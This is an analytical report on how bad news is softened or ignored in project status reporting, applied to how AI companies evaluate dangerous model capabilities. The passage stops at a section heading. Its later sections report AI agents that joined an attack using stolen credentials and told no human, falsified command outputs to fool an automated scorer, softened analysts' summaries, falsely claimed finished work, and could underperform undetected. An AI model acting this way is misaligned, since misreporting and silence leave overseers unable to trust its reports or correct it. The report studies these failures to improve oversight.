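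*Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) similarly distinguishes optimism bias, a tendency to expect plans to turn out well, from strategic misrepresentation, in which people slant information for political reasons. It argues that strategic misrepresentation probably matters most in very large projects. In practice the two are hard to separate. An evaluator who hopes a model is safe may stop testing as soon as the score looks reassuring, then sincerely report that score.

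### How often managers shade their reports

*The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting* (Snow, Keil and Wallace, 2007) gives the best-known estimate of how often managers slant their status reports. The work grew out of a simulation model and drew on the opinions of a few risk experts and 56 project managers. It suggested that managers slant 60% of their reports on high-risk projects, and that optimistic slants are about twice as common as pessimistic ones. About 40% of all reports on such projects would therefore be more optimistic than the manager is.

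Some managers said they reported a troubled project as healthy because they expected it to work out in the end, and fear of how management would react was one of the main motives. Others exaggerated their troubles to get extra time or money in case they needed it later. An evaluator might similarly describe a result as more alarming than it seemed to get another week of testing.

These figures are estimates, and nobody has counted how often it happens across the industry. Keil, Smith and colleagues wrote in *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (2014) that the exact frequency is unknown, although two of them had studied the problem for more than a decade.

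Kaufmann examined real status reports in a doctoral dissertation, and *The performance effects of optimistic and pessimistic project status reporting behavior* (Kaufmann and Kock, 2023) is the journal version. The 46,474 monthly reports covered 1,229 projects between 2006 and 2016 at one large company that builds complex machinery to order. Since there was no record of each project's true state, Kaufmann used a statistical model to predict which colour an average manager would have reported, given facts such as the project's size, age and profit margin. Managers reported the predicted colour 68% of the time, a worse one 18% of the time and a better one 14% of the time.

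Kaufmann compared managers with each other, not with what they privately believed, so the fact that gloomy reports outnumbered rosy ones doesn't show that managers rarely soften bad news. If every manager in the company habitually reported failing projects as amber, the model would predict amber for those projects and the habit would not show up as bias.

The model also predicted green, the best colour, for about half of the reports, so managers had more opportunities to be gloomier than the model than to be more optimistic. By calculation from Kaufmann's figures, they reported something worse than green in 30% of the cases where the model predicted green, and something better than red in 29% of the cases where, by their own colleagues' standard, it predicted red.

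Kaufmann had expected these rosy reports to harm projects, but found the opposite. Three months after a rosy report, a project's expected final profit margin was about three points higher than after a neutral one, other things being equal. Finished projects with rosier reports also tended to have higher final margins, so managers' optimism in their forecasts can't be the only explanation.

A project manager may give a rosy report to keep senior managers from interfering while the problem is being fixed. Alternatively, a good manager may correctly expect to solve a problem that would defeat an average one. In that case, the rosy report is honest and reflects knowledge that the project data do not show. An evaluator may also know more than a test score shows, so requiring everyone to report by formula could lose useful information.

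The first explanation is less reassuring for AI companies. A manager who gets a late machine order back on schedule without reporting the delay has probably helped the company. But if a team lead works on a fix for a dangerous capability without reporting it, executives decide on a release without knowing that it needs a fix, and outsiders bear much of the risk if the fix fails.

### What managers said about their executives

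In 2009 Charalambos Iacovou, Ronald Thompson and H. Jeff Smith published a survey of 561 project managers, covering how often they slanted their reports to executives optimistically or pessimistically, the quality of their reporting, and how their projects performed. Optimistic bias lowered the quality of reporting, while pessimistic bias had no significant effect on it. Projects with better reporting performed better.

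Iacovou and colleagues also tested five features of the relationship between the manager and the executive. Three affected biased reporting directly: the executive's power, the manager's trust in the executive, and how well the executive communicated. The executive's familiarity with software development and whether the two people belonged to the same organisation had only indirect effects, through other features of the relationship.

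Power and trust plausibly affect how candid a status report is. A manager has more to lose by sending a red report to someone who controls promotions and budgets, and less to fear if that person has taken bad news well before. The same manager might therefore send a frank report to one executive and a flattering one to another, so bias depends on the recipient as well as the manager's honesty.

Personal traits and the wider organisation also seem to affect misreporting. In other surveys that Keil and colleagues describe, the same researchers found more of it among people who were ambitious or inclined to take risks, and in organisations where self-interest dominated. They found less where people thought everyone followed the rules strictly.

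The survey is weaker evidence about harm than about motives. Project failure could cause optimistic reports as well as result from them, because a manager on a failing project has more bad news to hide. Kaufmann also points out that Iacovou and colleagues did not report how much biased reporting affected project outcomes. The survey and Kaufmann's data conflict on whether rosy reports go with worse projects, and neither shows what causes what. Both still indicate that executives can't take the reports at face value.

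At an AI company, a team lead decides how frankly to report to the executives, and the evaluators decide how frankly to report to the lead. Even if the executives trust the lead completely, the lead may be passing on a finding that a nervous evaluator has already toned down.

### How people mislead without a false statement

Keil and colleagues studied how this happens by interviewing 95 people about nine software projects in one American state government. An independent oversight board rated each project green, yellow or red every month and could cut off its funding. When the study began, the board rated eight projects green and one yellow. The researchers found some misreporting in eight of the nine, though that doesn't mean all eight were failing.

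Much of the misreporting left facts out without stating anything plainly false. On one project, a large public safety system that had already cost more than $25 million, managers and staff answered only the questions the board asked, which they called "self-censoring". On another, managers reported that the schedule had slipped but did not explain why, and the state paid out half the vendor's budget when the vendor had delivered only a tenth of the functions. On a third, managers met their deadlines by cutting features from each release and did not report the cuts.

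Evaluators and their managers could use similar tactics. The examples on the right are invented:

| What people did on a government project | What it could look like in an AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Answered only the questions that the board asked | The form asks for a score, so nobody mentions that the model's tools were broken for half of the test |
| Reported unfinished work as complete, and moved the rest to a "phase 2" | The team marks the biology tests as complete and lists the hardest one as future work |
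| Relabelled an overlooked $500,000 cost as an operating expense | The team files a model's escape from its test environment as a network fault |
| Sent 12 pages of issues without tracking any of them | The worst result appears as item 31 in an appendix |

A more detailed report is not always more candid. The board's auditors called the 12-page report inadequate because a reader could not tell which problems mattered or whether anyone was dealing with them.

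On another project, team leaders passed on only what they thought relevant to their own teams, so the combined report was inadequate, though nobody seems to have planned to mislead anyone. One observer told the researchers that the only way to find out what was going on was to talk to people in the hall. A finding about a model's behaviour could go unreported in the same way if a security team and a research team each left it for the other to report.

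Staff on these projects reported to an outside board that many of them resented, and some of their tactics were a response to its scrutiny. An AI evaluator's first reader, by contrast, is normally a colleague. But later readers at an AI company, such as a panel that reviews a model before release, are more like the board, because they know less about the work and can delay it.

### What happens over several layers

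Large organisations often have several people between the engineer and the executive, and each may summarise the report they receive. In *Project Status Reports*, Ambler describes a project whose staff clearly reported red. The project manager played it safe and reported yellow, and the manager above reported green. The report that reached the chief information officer described a team enjoying its challenges. This is one practitioner's anecdote, but it shows how two modest changes can reverse a message.

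Suppose a red result passes through four people on its way up, each with an independent 80% chance of reporting it as red, and no one restores a warning that someone earlier removed. The chance that the result arrives as red is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The warning is more likely than not to be lost, even though each person is fairly reliable.

An executive who sees green also needs to know how much comfort to take from it. Suppose that 20% of projects are in trouble and that 5% of the sound ones wrongly arrive as red. For 1,000 projects, counting every report that isn't red as green, the executive sees:

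| | Arrives red | Arrives green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In trouble | 82 | 118 | 200 |
| Sound | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| All projects | 122 | 878 | 1,000 |

Of the 878 green projects, 118 are in trouble, or about 13%. The executive started with a 20% chance of trouble, so the green report provides little reassurance. With only one layer, the chance of trouble behind a green report would be 5%. A red report is still informative after four layers, since 82 of the 122 red projects, or 67%, are in trouble. An executive in this company should therefore take every red report seriously and remain cautious after a green one.

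For a red result to arrive as red 90% of the time, each of the four layers would have to pass it on as red about 97% of the time, which would take very reliable people. Removing layers is easier. With two layers, each still passing it on as red 80% of the time, the result would arrive as red 64% of the time.

The assumption of independence is probably wrong, because something that makes one person reluctant to pass on a result, such as an approaching launch, will often affect the next person too. Suppose half of all bad results are easy to report, and each layer passes them on 95% of the time, while the other half are awkward, and each layer passes them on 65% of the time. The average is still 80%, but executives now hear about 81% of the easy results and only 18% of the awkward ones, or about 50% overall. That total is higher than before, but the many easy results that arrive may convince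 executives that bad news reaches them without difficulty.

Layers can also correct each other. A team lead may recognise that a nervous evaluator has understated something, or may ask to see the raw results. OpenAI's route from evaluator to chief executive also has several steps, but its Safety Advisory Group can order more tests, so it is better able to find a warning that was softened earlier than a manager who only copies a status colour into a chart. However, the group can do this only if something in the report makes its members suspicious.

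### Weak tests and misleading thresholds

Both of Snow and Keil's stages apply to dangerous capability evaluations. Weak elicitation belongs to the first, because it misleads the evaluator about the model before anyone writes a report.

The error can be large. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critical review of reports on models from spring 2025, gives several examples. In one, Anthropic tested two of its models on part of a benchmark for AI research tasks and reported scores of 0.21 for the older model and 0.24 for the newer. METR had earlier reached 0.51 with the older model. Anthropic said that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. But if even part of the gap between Anthropic's and METR's results came from elicitation, the testing method affected the score much more than the choice of model did.

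In another case, Meta tested a model's hacking ability, and other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation. On one set of tests, performance rose from 5% to 100%. The model still lacked dangerous abilities, as Meta had concluded, but Meta's low scores had not justified that conclusion.

A model's reported score also depends on how many attempts it gets. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research ability, then allowed the model several attempts and reported about 0.72. Such a large change is possible because a model that solves a task on 10% of its attempts will solve it at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). Whether 10% or 65% is the better measure depends on how the model could cause harm. The 65% figure is more relevant when an attacker can check whether an attempt worked and try again.

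These examples show that an honest evaluator can be badly wrong, but AI Lab Watch acknowledges that it chose them because they were bad, so they can't show how common weak elicitation is.

A status report can soften a finding when its writer reduces a range of scores and doubts to "threshold not reached". Suppose a company sets its threshold at 70 on some test, and a model scores 66. The evaluator represents the uncertainty about the model's real ability as a bell curve centred on 66 with a standard deviation of 5, which implies about a 21% chance that it is above 70. A second model scores 45 with the same uncertainty, so the chance that it is above 70 is practically zero, yet the summary for both models is "threshold not reached".

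Now suppose the evaluator also thinks better elicitation would add five points to the first model's score. The centre of the curve moves to 71, and the chance that the model is over the threshold rises to 58%. The evaluator now believes the model is probably dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. The recorded score is still 66, so a manager can write "threshold not reached" without lying.

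A threshold also gives people a reason to shade results close to it. Kaufmann notes that companies usually attach consequences to each status colour, such as an audit or a change in funding. Crossing a capability threshold can have much larger consequences, including a halt in development. If the threshold is 70, someone who excludes a doubtful test run and so lowers a score from 71 to 69 may spare the company months of work, while lowering a score from 45 to 43 would make no difference. Researchers should therefore look for shading mainly in scores just below the threshold. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, which sit below its critical levels, could make such scores more visible, but they also create a second line that people may be tempted to stay under.

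### What published evaluation reports leave unexplained

Published evaluation reports give outsiders some idea of how companies move from scores to conclusions. AI Lab Watch's main complaint was that companies seldom explained this step. The results often looked strong, yet companies concluded that their models were safe enough without saying what results would have changed their minds.

OpenAI's report on its model o3, for example, gave results from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On the first, o3 scored so well that OpenAI said the test was close to losing its usefulness. On the other three, OpenAI's models matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI acknowledged that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but concluded that they had not reached its High threshold. AI Lab Watch could not find an explanation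 for this conclusion.

The other companies' reports had similar gaps. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet help enough with the hardest steps of making a weapon, but published only the results of six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern for biological weapons, but mostly didn't explain what those thresholds meant. AI Lab Watch accepted that Google DeepMind's hacking scores were low enough to suggest its conclusion on hacking was right, though the company had not published its thresholds.

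A caveat can get lost when someone writes a new report, as happened with Anthropic's results on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills. Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 3.7 said that scores had become too high for the test to rule out danger. According to AI Lab Watch, the report on the Claude 4 models left this out and said that the models were below the threshold. Someone who read only the later report would have been more reassured by the result than the earlier report justified. The omission may have been an oversight, or Anthropic may have had a reason to change its mind.

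This criticism concerns reports from 2025, and OpenAI's 2026 account of Astra avoids some of their faults. OpenAI questioned Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench and, before it had a final answer, announced that it could not rule out Critical capability. "Cannot rule out" is a better summary than a yes or no because it shows that the evaluators are unsure. Anthropic's 2026 policy also provides for Risk Reports that explain the company's reasoning, which is roughly what AI Lab Watch had asked for.

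But Astra is an easy case, because OpenAI concluded that the model was dangerous, and striking attacks on a browser and an operating system support that conclusion well. AI Lab Watch mostly criticised the opposite conclusion, that a model was not dangerous enough to need more protection. That conclusion requires more evidence, because testers have to show that they would have found the ability if it existed. Showing this has become harder since 2025, because Astra could deliberately underperform in adversarial tests without detection. A low score from such a model is less reassuring than the same score from an older one.

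Public reports do not show what staff told executives. OpenAI's leaders may have received a careful explanation of the o3 results or only one line about them, so a badly argued public report is not evidence that anybody softened a finding inside the company.

The gaps do justify some suspicion. Companies have good reasons to withhold dangerous details, but a company could say in general terms how far above an expert's score a model would have to be to change its conclusion, and AI Lab Watch thought this should be easy. If the company had settled the question internally, it could probably have published a version of the answer. Perhaps it preferred not to commit itself in public, or perhaps nobody had decided in advance what would count as too dangerous. The second would be worse, because whoever wrote the summary could then have decided after seeing the results.

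### What a short summary can keep

All summaries leave things out. An executive who decides on several models a year, each with dozens of tests, can't read every log and needs somebody else to judge what matters. The government team that sent its auditors 12 pages of issues left out very little, but this didn't help its readers.

A short summary can still keep the information that would change a decision. For a model that scored 66, it could read: "The model scored 66 against a threshold of 70. The tester had two days for elicitation and expects that a determined user could add about five points. The tester thinks it more likely than not that the model is over the threshold. One reviewer disagrees, because the test rewards memorised answers." This takes perhaps twenty seconds to read, and it includes the raw score, the tester's judgement and a dissent, each of which an executive can ask about.

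Keeping the raw score in the report lets later readers compare it with the threshold themselves, so nobody along the way can quietly turn 66 into "well below". The evaluator's judgement can add what the score leaves out, such as how rushed the test was. Keeping both also makes softening easier to notice. If the score is close to the threshold and the evaluator is worried, but the final status is green, somebody in between must have had a reason, and the executive can ask for it.

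It is best to quote the judgement and any dissent directly. A manager who paraphrases "I think this is over the line" as "some uncertainty remains" weakens the concern, and similar changes across four layers of reporting can remove it entirely. AI agents could make the same kind of change if they write the summaries.

A fuller summary has drawbacks. Evaluators who know that executives will read their exact words may write more cautiously, and a lone dissenter is easy to identify even if unnamed. If every summary includes a doubt, readers may also stop noticing doubts. Giving a probability helps with this last problem, because readers can tell a doubt expressed as "58%" from one expressed as "2%".

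A clear agreement about what status reports should contain may help too. On the one government project where Keil and colleagues found no misreporting, the staff had made such an agreement with the auditors. This is only one project, and its managers may simply have had less to hide. But an AI company could easily do the same before testing begins, when nobody knows the score yet.

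## When AI agents write the reports

AI companies now use their own models to run tests, score answers and summarise the results. A model may therefore process a worrying result before any person sees it, and whether anyone learns of it can depend on whether the model reports it.

### How much of the work AI agents do

Anthropic's documents show it using AI at several stages. When the company released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, its main evidence that the model seldom deceived users or helped them do harm came from what it called an "automated alignment assessment". *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the testing of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for examining the model's internal states reviewed each test transcript, and a judge, which cheema takes to be a model, then scored it from 1 to 10. The scores suggested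 that in 43% of the transcripts, Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let that influence its behavior.

Models also work on the tests and the conclusions. The essay *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* quotes Anthropic's admission that, under time pressure, it used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was evaluating Opus 4.6. Anthropic acknowledged a "potential risk" that a misaligned model could influence the system built to measure it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned models.

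These examples aren't enough to calculate a percentage, and people still decide whether to release a model. But when a model reads a thousand transcripts and flags ten, it largely determines which ones a person will read.

### Agents that saw an attack and told nobody

The best evidence on how agents behave as witnesses comes from METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI staff had failed to anticipate after two early sightings. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

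Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. But a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents, fewer than one in 200, that considered telling a human about the misconduct, and none of them did.

One agent noticed exposed credentials, considered whether to report them and concluded that this wasn't its task. Others saw no easy way to reach a person and did not look for one. Some posted their concerns on the message board, treating the other agents as the proper authority.

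In the step model of reporting, these agents completed the first step by recognizing that something was wrong, but few took responsibility for telling anyone. The presence of other agents may have contributed. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, noted "peers doing it" and carried on. This resembles the seizure experiment, in which people were less likely to get help if they thought others were listening. But most of these agents were taking part in the attack, whereas the bystanders had not caused the seizure. An agent whose only job is to check another model's work might behave differently.

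A few agents did object. One decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another had the power to shut down some of Hugging Face's machines and held back on ethical grounds, though it kept using stolen credentials. When an agent asked the board for permission to email a researcher for access to private data, another vetoed the email as manipulative, and the agent that had asked obeyed. After seeing a private key in some logs, one agent called on the board for urgent containment.

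Agents also gave each other bad news quite freely. Several promptly apologised after setting off false alarms on the board, and a coordinating agent asked for negative results as well as positive ones. They evidently weren't reluctant to admit failure in general. News of a failed experiment helped the other agents, but a message to a human would probably have ended the project.

### Records that agents had altered

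In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents falsified outputs, so the record showed a command returning something it had not. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts, and showed only rare and weak signs of intent to deceive people. The investigators could not rule out having missed subtler falsification.

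A manager who doubts a report would normally check the logs, since a human evaluator who plays down a result usually leaves them unchanged. But if the agent under test can change the logs, they may be unreliable too.

### An AI analyst that softened the story

The investigators had six days at OpenAI, and many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Sol was also one of the two models in the incident, where it ran about 5% of the agents involved. The investigation could not have been done in six days without AI, but the investigators warned that they had to trust these agents to a substantial extent.

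The agents made mistakes that took some time to discover. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Their reports were long and hard to follow, and often failed to highlight the most important results.

The agents' summaries also softened what had happened. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and the investigators feared that this had made their own impression too charitable.

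They did not catch Sol lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed. The count of three to six agents may also be missing cases, because it too came from an automated search. Some of the search's ten hits were false alarms, and nobody could check 1,300 very long transcripts for cases it had missed. The reasons the agents gave for their silence also come from an AI analyst's summary, although the quotations support them.

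The investigators thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. Sol's performance is better evidence about AI evaluators than the conduct of the agents in the attack, because Sol was doing an evaluator's job. It suggests that a finding could be weakened in the first summary, before it reaches any nervous employee.

### An experiment on withholding bad news

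In *Nothing to Declare*, Chidichimo and Wallis (2026) tested whether a model would disclose bad news when it had a clear duty to. They mainly studied the effects of interfering with the model's internal workings, but only their comparison results from the unaltered model appear here.

The model played a worker in five situations, each involving an incident. It was told that it had to disclose the incident even though somebody had already fixed the immediate problem, and that doing so would cancel a bonus or endanger funding. It then chose whether to disclose the incident, and had three chances to revise its decision.

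Sometimes the model acted alone. Sometimes it belonged to a team of five whose other members sent no messages and always voted to disclose. In a third version, all five members were working copies of the model that could read each other's messages, and the team concealed the incident if at least three voted to omit it. Each figure comes from 200 runs:

| Incident | Model omitted it when alone | Model omitted it in a silent team | Active team concealed it |
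|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed customer records | 8% | 15% | 5% |
| Serious reaction in a clinical trial | 6% | 7% | 1% |
| Dangerous germs at a food plant | 2% | 7% | 0.5% |
| Skipped aircraft inspection | 3% | 8% | 0.5% |
| False statistic in a news story | 31% | 29% | 4.5% |

The model usually disclosed the problem. It was most reluctant in the news case, perhaps because disclosure there required a public correction. Joining a silent team made omission more common in three cases but made little difference in the clinical trial and the news story. In these runs, the model could see its own earlier messages. When it couldn't, joining a silent team had a larger effect on some tasks, raising omission from 11% to 34% for the customer records and from 6% to about 23% for the aircraft inspection.

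A majority vote hides individual omissions, so the low figures for active teams don't show that teamwork makes models honest. If five agents each independently left out the customer records 15% of the time, at least three of them would do so in only about 2.7% of runs, compared with the actual figure of 5%. Talking does seem to have helped in the news case, since teams concealed the error in 12.5% of runs when members could not read each other's messages.

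Status reports pass from one author to the next and seldom go to a vote, so a single omission by a person or an AI agent can be enough to keep a dangerous capability finding from later readers.

The model, Qwen3.5-4B, is far smaller than those leading companies use, so the percentages are weak evidence of how Claude or GPT would behave. The pattern is still interesting because the model could not spend a bonus. It may have kept quiet because people in its training texts often do when money is at stake.

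### False reports of success

A more ordinary fault in larger models is reporting unfinished work as finished. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents material to review and found that in 67.9% of runs they left at least one required file unread. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report that either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Runs with such claims were also more likely to miss planted defects. In a dangerous capability evaluation, such an agent could report that it had read every transcript and found nothing alarming, even though it never opened the file that contained an alarming one.

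AI agents seem much less likely to report a failure as a success when someone else can check the result. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied 9,876 customer-service runs by models from eight families. Agents confidently claimed success in 44% to 52% of their failures when only they could see and change the system, but in 3% when a simulated customer could check the result independently. Greater honesty may not explain the whole gap, because the tasks differed in other ways and a customer who notices a problem can prompt the agent to fix it.

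A second AI may not be a good check on an agent's report. In the same study, AI judges often took an agent's confident wording as evidence that the agent had succeeded. Much simpler statistical detectors found four to eight times as many false successes for the same amount of human review.

Anthropic reported a related problem in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a document on the model's abilities and risks. It wrote that the model was "less honest under pressure" than other recent Claude models and more often went along with instructions to assert things it knew to be false. Anthropic's monitoring found no case of the model deliberately underperforming, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures in OpenAI's own tests does not establish reliability.

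An outside tester at first trusted a newer Claude model, Fable 5.2, over the automated grader that accused it of cheating, because the model's explanations sounded so honest (peralice, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). In fact, the model had misstated numbers in its own code, and the differences were material. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

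### Whether this is a mum effect

People keep quiet partly to protect their careers and relationships. A model has neither, but its training could produce similar behaviour. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores well across many attempted tasks. Suppose success scores 1 point and an honest admission of failure scores 0. If the grader catches a share *d* of false claims of success and deducts *c* points for each, a false claim scores an average of (1 − *d*) − *dc*. Honesty scores better only if *c* is greater than (1 − *d*)/*d*. A grader that catches half the false claims must deduct more than 1 point for each, while one that catches a tenth must deduct more than 9. Training could therefore lead a model to admit failures that are easy to check and cover up those that aren't, as information asymmetry leads people to do.

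Agents also fail to report because of ordinary errors. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tested agents as office colleagues, counted 108 failed checks where the agent had worked out an answer or built a file but never sent it. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) found that agents nearly always gave a required final reply, but made only about 44% to 57% of the required reports during a task, depending on the form of the report. Forgetting is a likelier explanation for these missing reports than fear of giving bad news. The omissions may be just as harmful to safety, since a warning is most useful before the test has finished.

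An agent may also not know that anything went wrong. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose software tools had failed made up a result, or a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases. When the system explicitly told them of the failure, they reported it honestly. Adding one sentence to their instructions about what to do after a failure cut the dishonesty about tenfold, probably a larger effect than one sentence would have on an employee who expects to be punished.

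*Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes between an agent that faithfully reports a mistaken judgment and one that judges that a safety check failed but reports that it passed. This is Snow and Keil's distinction between error and bias, applied to AI agents. Researchers can sometimes tell the two apart by comparing an agent's report with its written reasoning, although that reasoning may be incomplete.

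Most of these studies had no good news to compare with the bad, so they cannot show a mum effect. A better experiment would give agents the same reporting duty in every run, with reassuring results in half the runs and alarming results in the rest. Agents that left out both kinds equally often would be forgetful, but if they left out mainly the alarming results, researchers could look for the reason by removing the threatened bonus from the scenario, or by testing the same model before and after reinforcement learning. The second test would probably need a company's help, because outsiders rarely have access to a model partway through its training.

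Another test is needed to explain why the agents in the Hugging Face attack stayed silent. Researchers could repeat a similar situation in a secure setting, give some agents a simple way to alert a person, and tell them that using it is part of the task. If those agents raised the alarm, the original ones mainly lacked a duty to report and a way to do it. If they still stayed silent, they probably prioritized finishing the task, or the other agents, over telling the people in charge.

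## When managers hear a warning and do not act

An executive can receive a finding promptly and in plain words and still not act on it. Mark Keil and Daniel Robey introduced the term "deaf effect" for this around 2000, after auditors told them about managers who continued troubled projects despite warnings. Cuellar (2009), in *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting*, counts three responses as deafness: a manager may not hear the bad news, may ignore it, or may overrule it and continue a failing project.

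### What auditors told researchers

Keil and Robey interviewed internal and external information systems auditors, whose job includes reporting trouble on software projects. Many described warnings that led managers to try to regain control of the project, cut its resources or end it. But managers also frequently ignored warnings.

One audit team could not persuade executives that a project's problems were serious. The team thought this was largely because the head of information systems and the project manager were telling the executives something different. Another team gave up on a vice-president who wouldn't listen and wrote to more senior executives. In a third case, an auditor kept writing reports until executives took the auditor to lunch, offered their thanks and said they no longer needed the auditor's services.

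Outside auditors could sometimes apply more pressure than employees, who can't easily threaten to leave when they have a mortgage to pay. One group of auditors told the chief information officer and the chief financial officer that it would walk out unless a project changed, and the project changed.

Even a chief executive can struggle to get others to accept a warning. In the early 1990s, the head of the London Stock Exchange wanted to scrap Taurus, a project to automate the settlement of share trades. The management researcher Helga Drummond described how other decision-makers at first refused to believe that Taurus might have to stop.

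Keil and Robey heard only the auditors' side. Auditors may remember the warnings that proved right better than the ones that didn't, and the executives might have described the same meetings as ordinary disagreements.

### Why managers stick with a failing plan

Psychologists studied escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a failing plan, long before the deaf effect had a name. In 1976 Barry Staw asked business students to play an executive who allocates research money to a company's divisions. Students who had chosen a division that then did badly tended to give it more money in the next round than students who had inherited someone else's bad choice. Staw argued that people want to justify their earlier decisions, and stopping would mean admitting a mistake.

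One estimate from around 2000 was that escalation occurs in 30% to 40% of software projects, with average overruns of more than 150% in time and cost.

Managers become harder to warn as they commit more to a project. A manager who has defended a project for two years has a personal reason to doubt bad news about it, and would have to explain where the money went if they stopped it. Ignoring one warning makes the next harder to accept, because the manager would also have to explain why they didn't stop the project sooner.

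Escalation of commitment fits dangerous capability findings less well, because a company really would lose something valuable by holding back a powerful model. It is more likely to affect decisions about the safety work itself. An executive who approved a monitoring system may resist evidence that it is inadequate, much as Staw's students stood by the division they had picked.

### How the messenger changes the message

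*The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (Cuellar, Keil and Johnson, 2006) describes a role-playing experiment on why people ignore warnings about failing projects. The experiment varied the credibility of the auditor who brought the bad news. Participants thought the message more relevant when the auditor was credible, and those who thought it relevant were more willing to stop the project. The auditor's gender also affected how relevant the message seemed, although gender has no bearing on whether a warning is true.

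*A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response* (Cuellar, 2007) describes an experiment in which 105 undergraduates made a decision that closely resembles the one before a model's release. Each student played a project leader who had just received a report of serious problems while management was pressing to put the system into use. The student could go ahead or hold the system back for more testing.

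Cuellar varied the reporter's credibility and whether reporting problems was part of the reporter's job. Both affected how relevant the students thought the report was. The students' view of the risk and their willingness to take risks also influenced the decision.

In *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation*, Lee, Cuellar and colleagues (2014) likewise found that people ignored bad news from someone who lacked credibility or had no official duty to report it. When the warning came from such a person, it seemed less relevant and the project seemed less risky. Men in the experiment saw less risk than women and were more willing to take it, so they were more likely to ignore the warning.

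An engineer who stumbles on strange behaviour in another team's test has no official role, so managers may take the report less seriously. This is worrying because tests only look for dangers that somebody thought of in advance, and the most surprising findings may therefore come from people like this engineer.

A manager can reasonably give more weight to a warning from a more credible evaluator. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A careful evaluator would flag about 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so their warning raises the chance of danger to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%. A more easily alarmed evaluator would flag about 80% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones, so their warning raises it only to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.36), or about 18%.

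If releasing a dangerous model would do harm worth 100 in arbitrary units, the manager can compare the expected harm with the cost of stopping:

| Situation | Expected harm from release | Cost of stopping | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful evaluator | 47 | 30 | Stop |
| Jumpy evaluator | 18 | 30 | Release |
| Careful evaluator, but the manager has publicly promised a launch date | 47 | 60 | Release |

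In the last case, the manager believes the warning as much as in the first, but releases the model because breaking the promise would be embarrassing. The manager could have decided differently if the promise had been less public, but better evidence from the evaluator might not have been enough.

### Partners and opponents

Managers sometimes ignore warnings even from a credible messenger. Nuijten (2012), in *Deaf Effect for Risk Warnings*, looked for explanations in the messenger's relationship with the manager, the wording of the message and how much control the manager felt over the project.

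Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (2016), in *Collaborative Partner or Opponent*, reported two experiments on the same influences. People who saw the messenger as a collaborative partner found the warning more relevant, perceived more risk and were less willing to continue the project than people who saw the messenger as an opponent.

Researchers later used a similar scenario with 88 American managers, who averaged 18 years of work experience. Each imagined owning a software project at an insurance company, where an internal auditor, Mr Johnson, had found serious problems and advised a change of course. In some versions Mr Johnson was a trusted partner who helped project owners succeed, and in others he had a long history of embarrassing them.

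Managers were less willing to continue when the warning came from a partner rather than an opponent, with a direct coefficient of −0.24. A partner's warning also made them more likely to think that their peers would change course, which brought the total to about −0.31. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 170 students in Belgium, the total was about −0.36.

The project had the same problems in every version of the scenario, so managers were reacting to the auditor's reputation. But the scenario stated outright that the auditor presented as an opponent did not deserve trust, which is seldom so clear in real relationships, and some participants may have done what the description implied.

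In the 2016 experiments, the relationship mattered less when the researchers described the outcomes as losses rather than gains. This may be because people often gamble when every option looks like a loss. A team lead who must choose between a missed launch and a possible disaster may therefore take the risk even when a trusted colleague advises against it. The relationship mattered more when participants felt they had a lot of control over the project. In his thesis, Cuellar found that an illusion of control and a sense that the organisation was highly political both increased deafness to warnings.

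How a messenger responds to an ignored warning can also change their relationship with the manager. Nuijten, Keil and colleagues (2019) found this in *Partners or opponents*, a study of auditors, who can act as inspectors or as consultants. An evaluator who keeps pressing the point may come to look like an opponent and become even easier to ignore, while one who drops the matter to stay friendly keeps the manager's trust but fails to get the warning across.

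### The emails to OpenAI's executives

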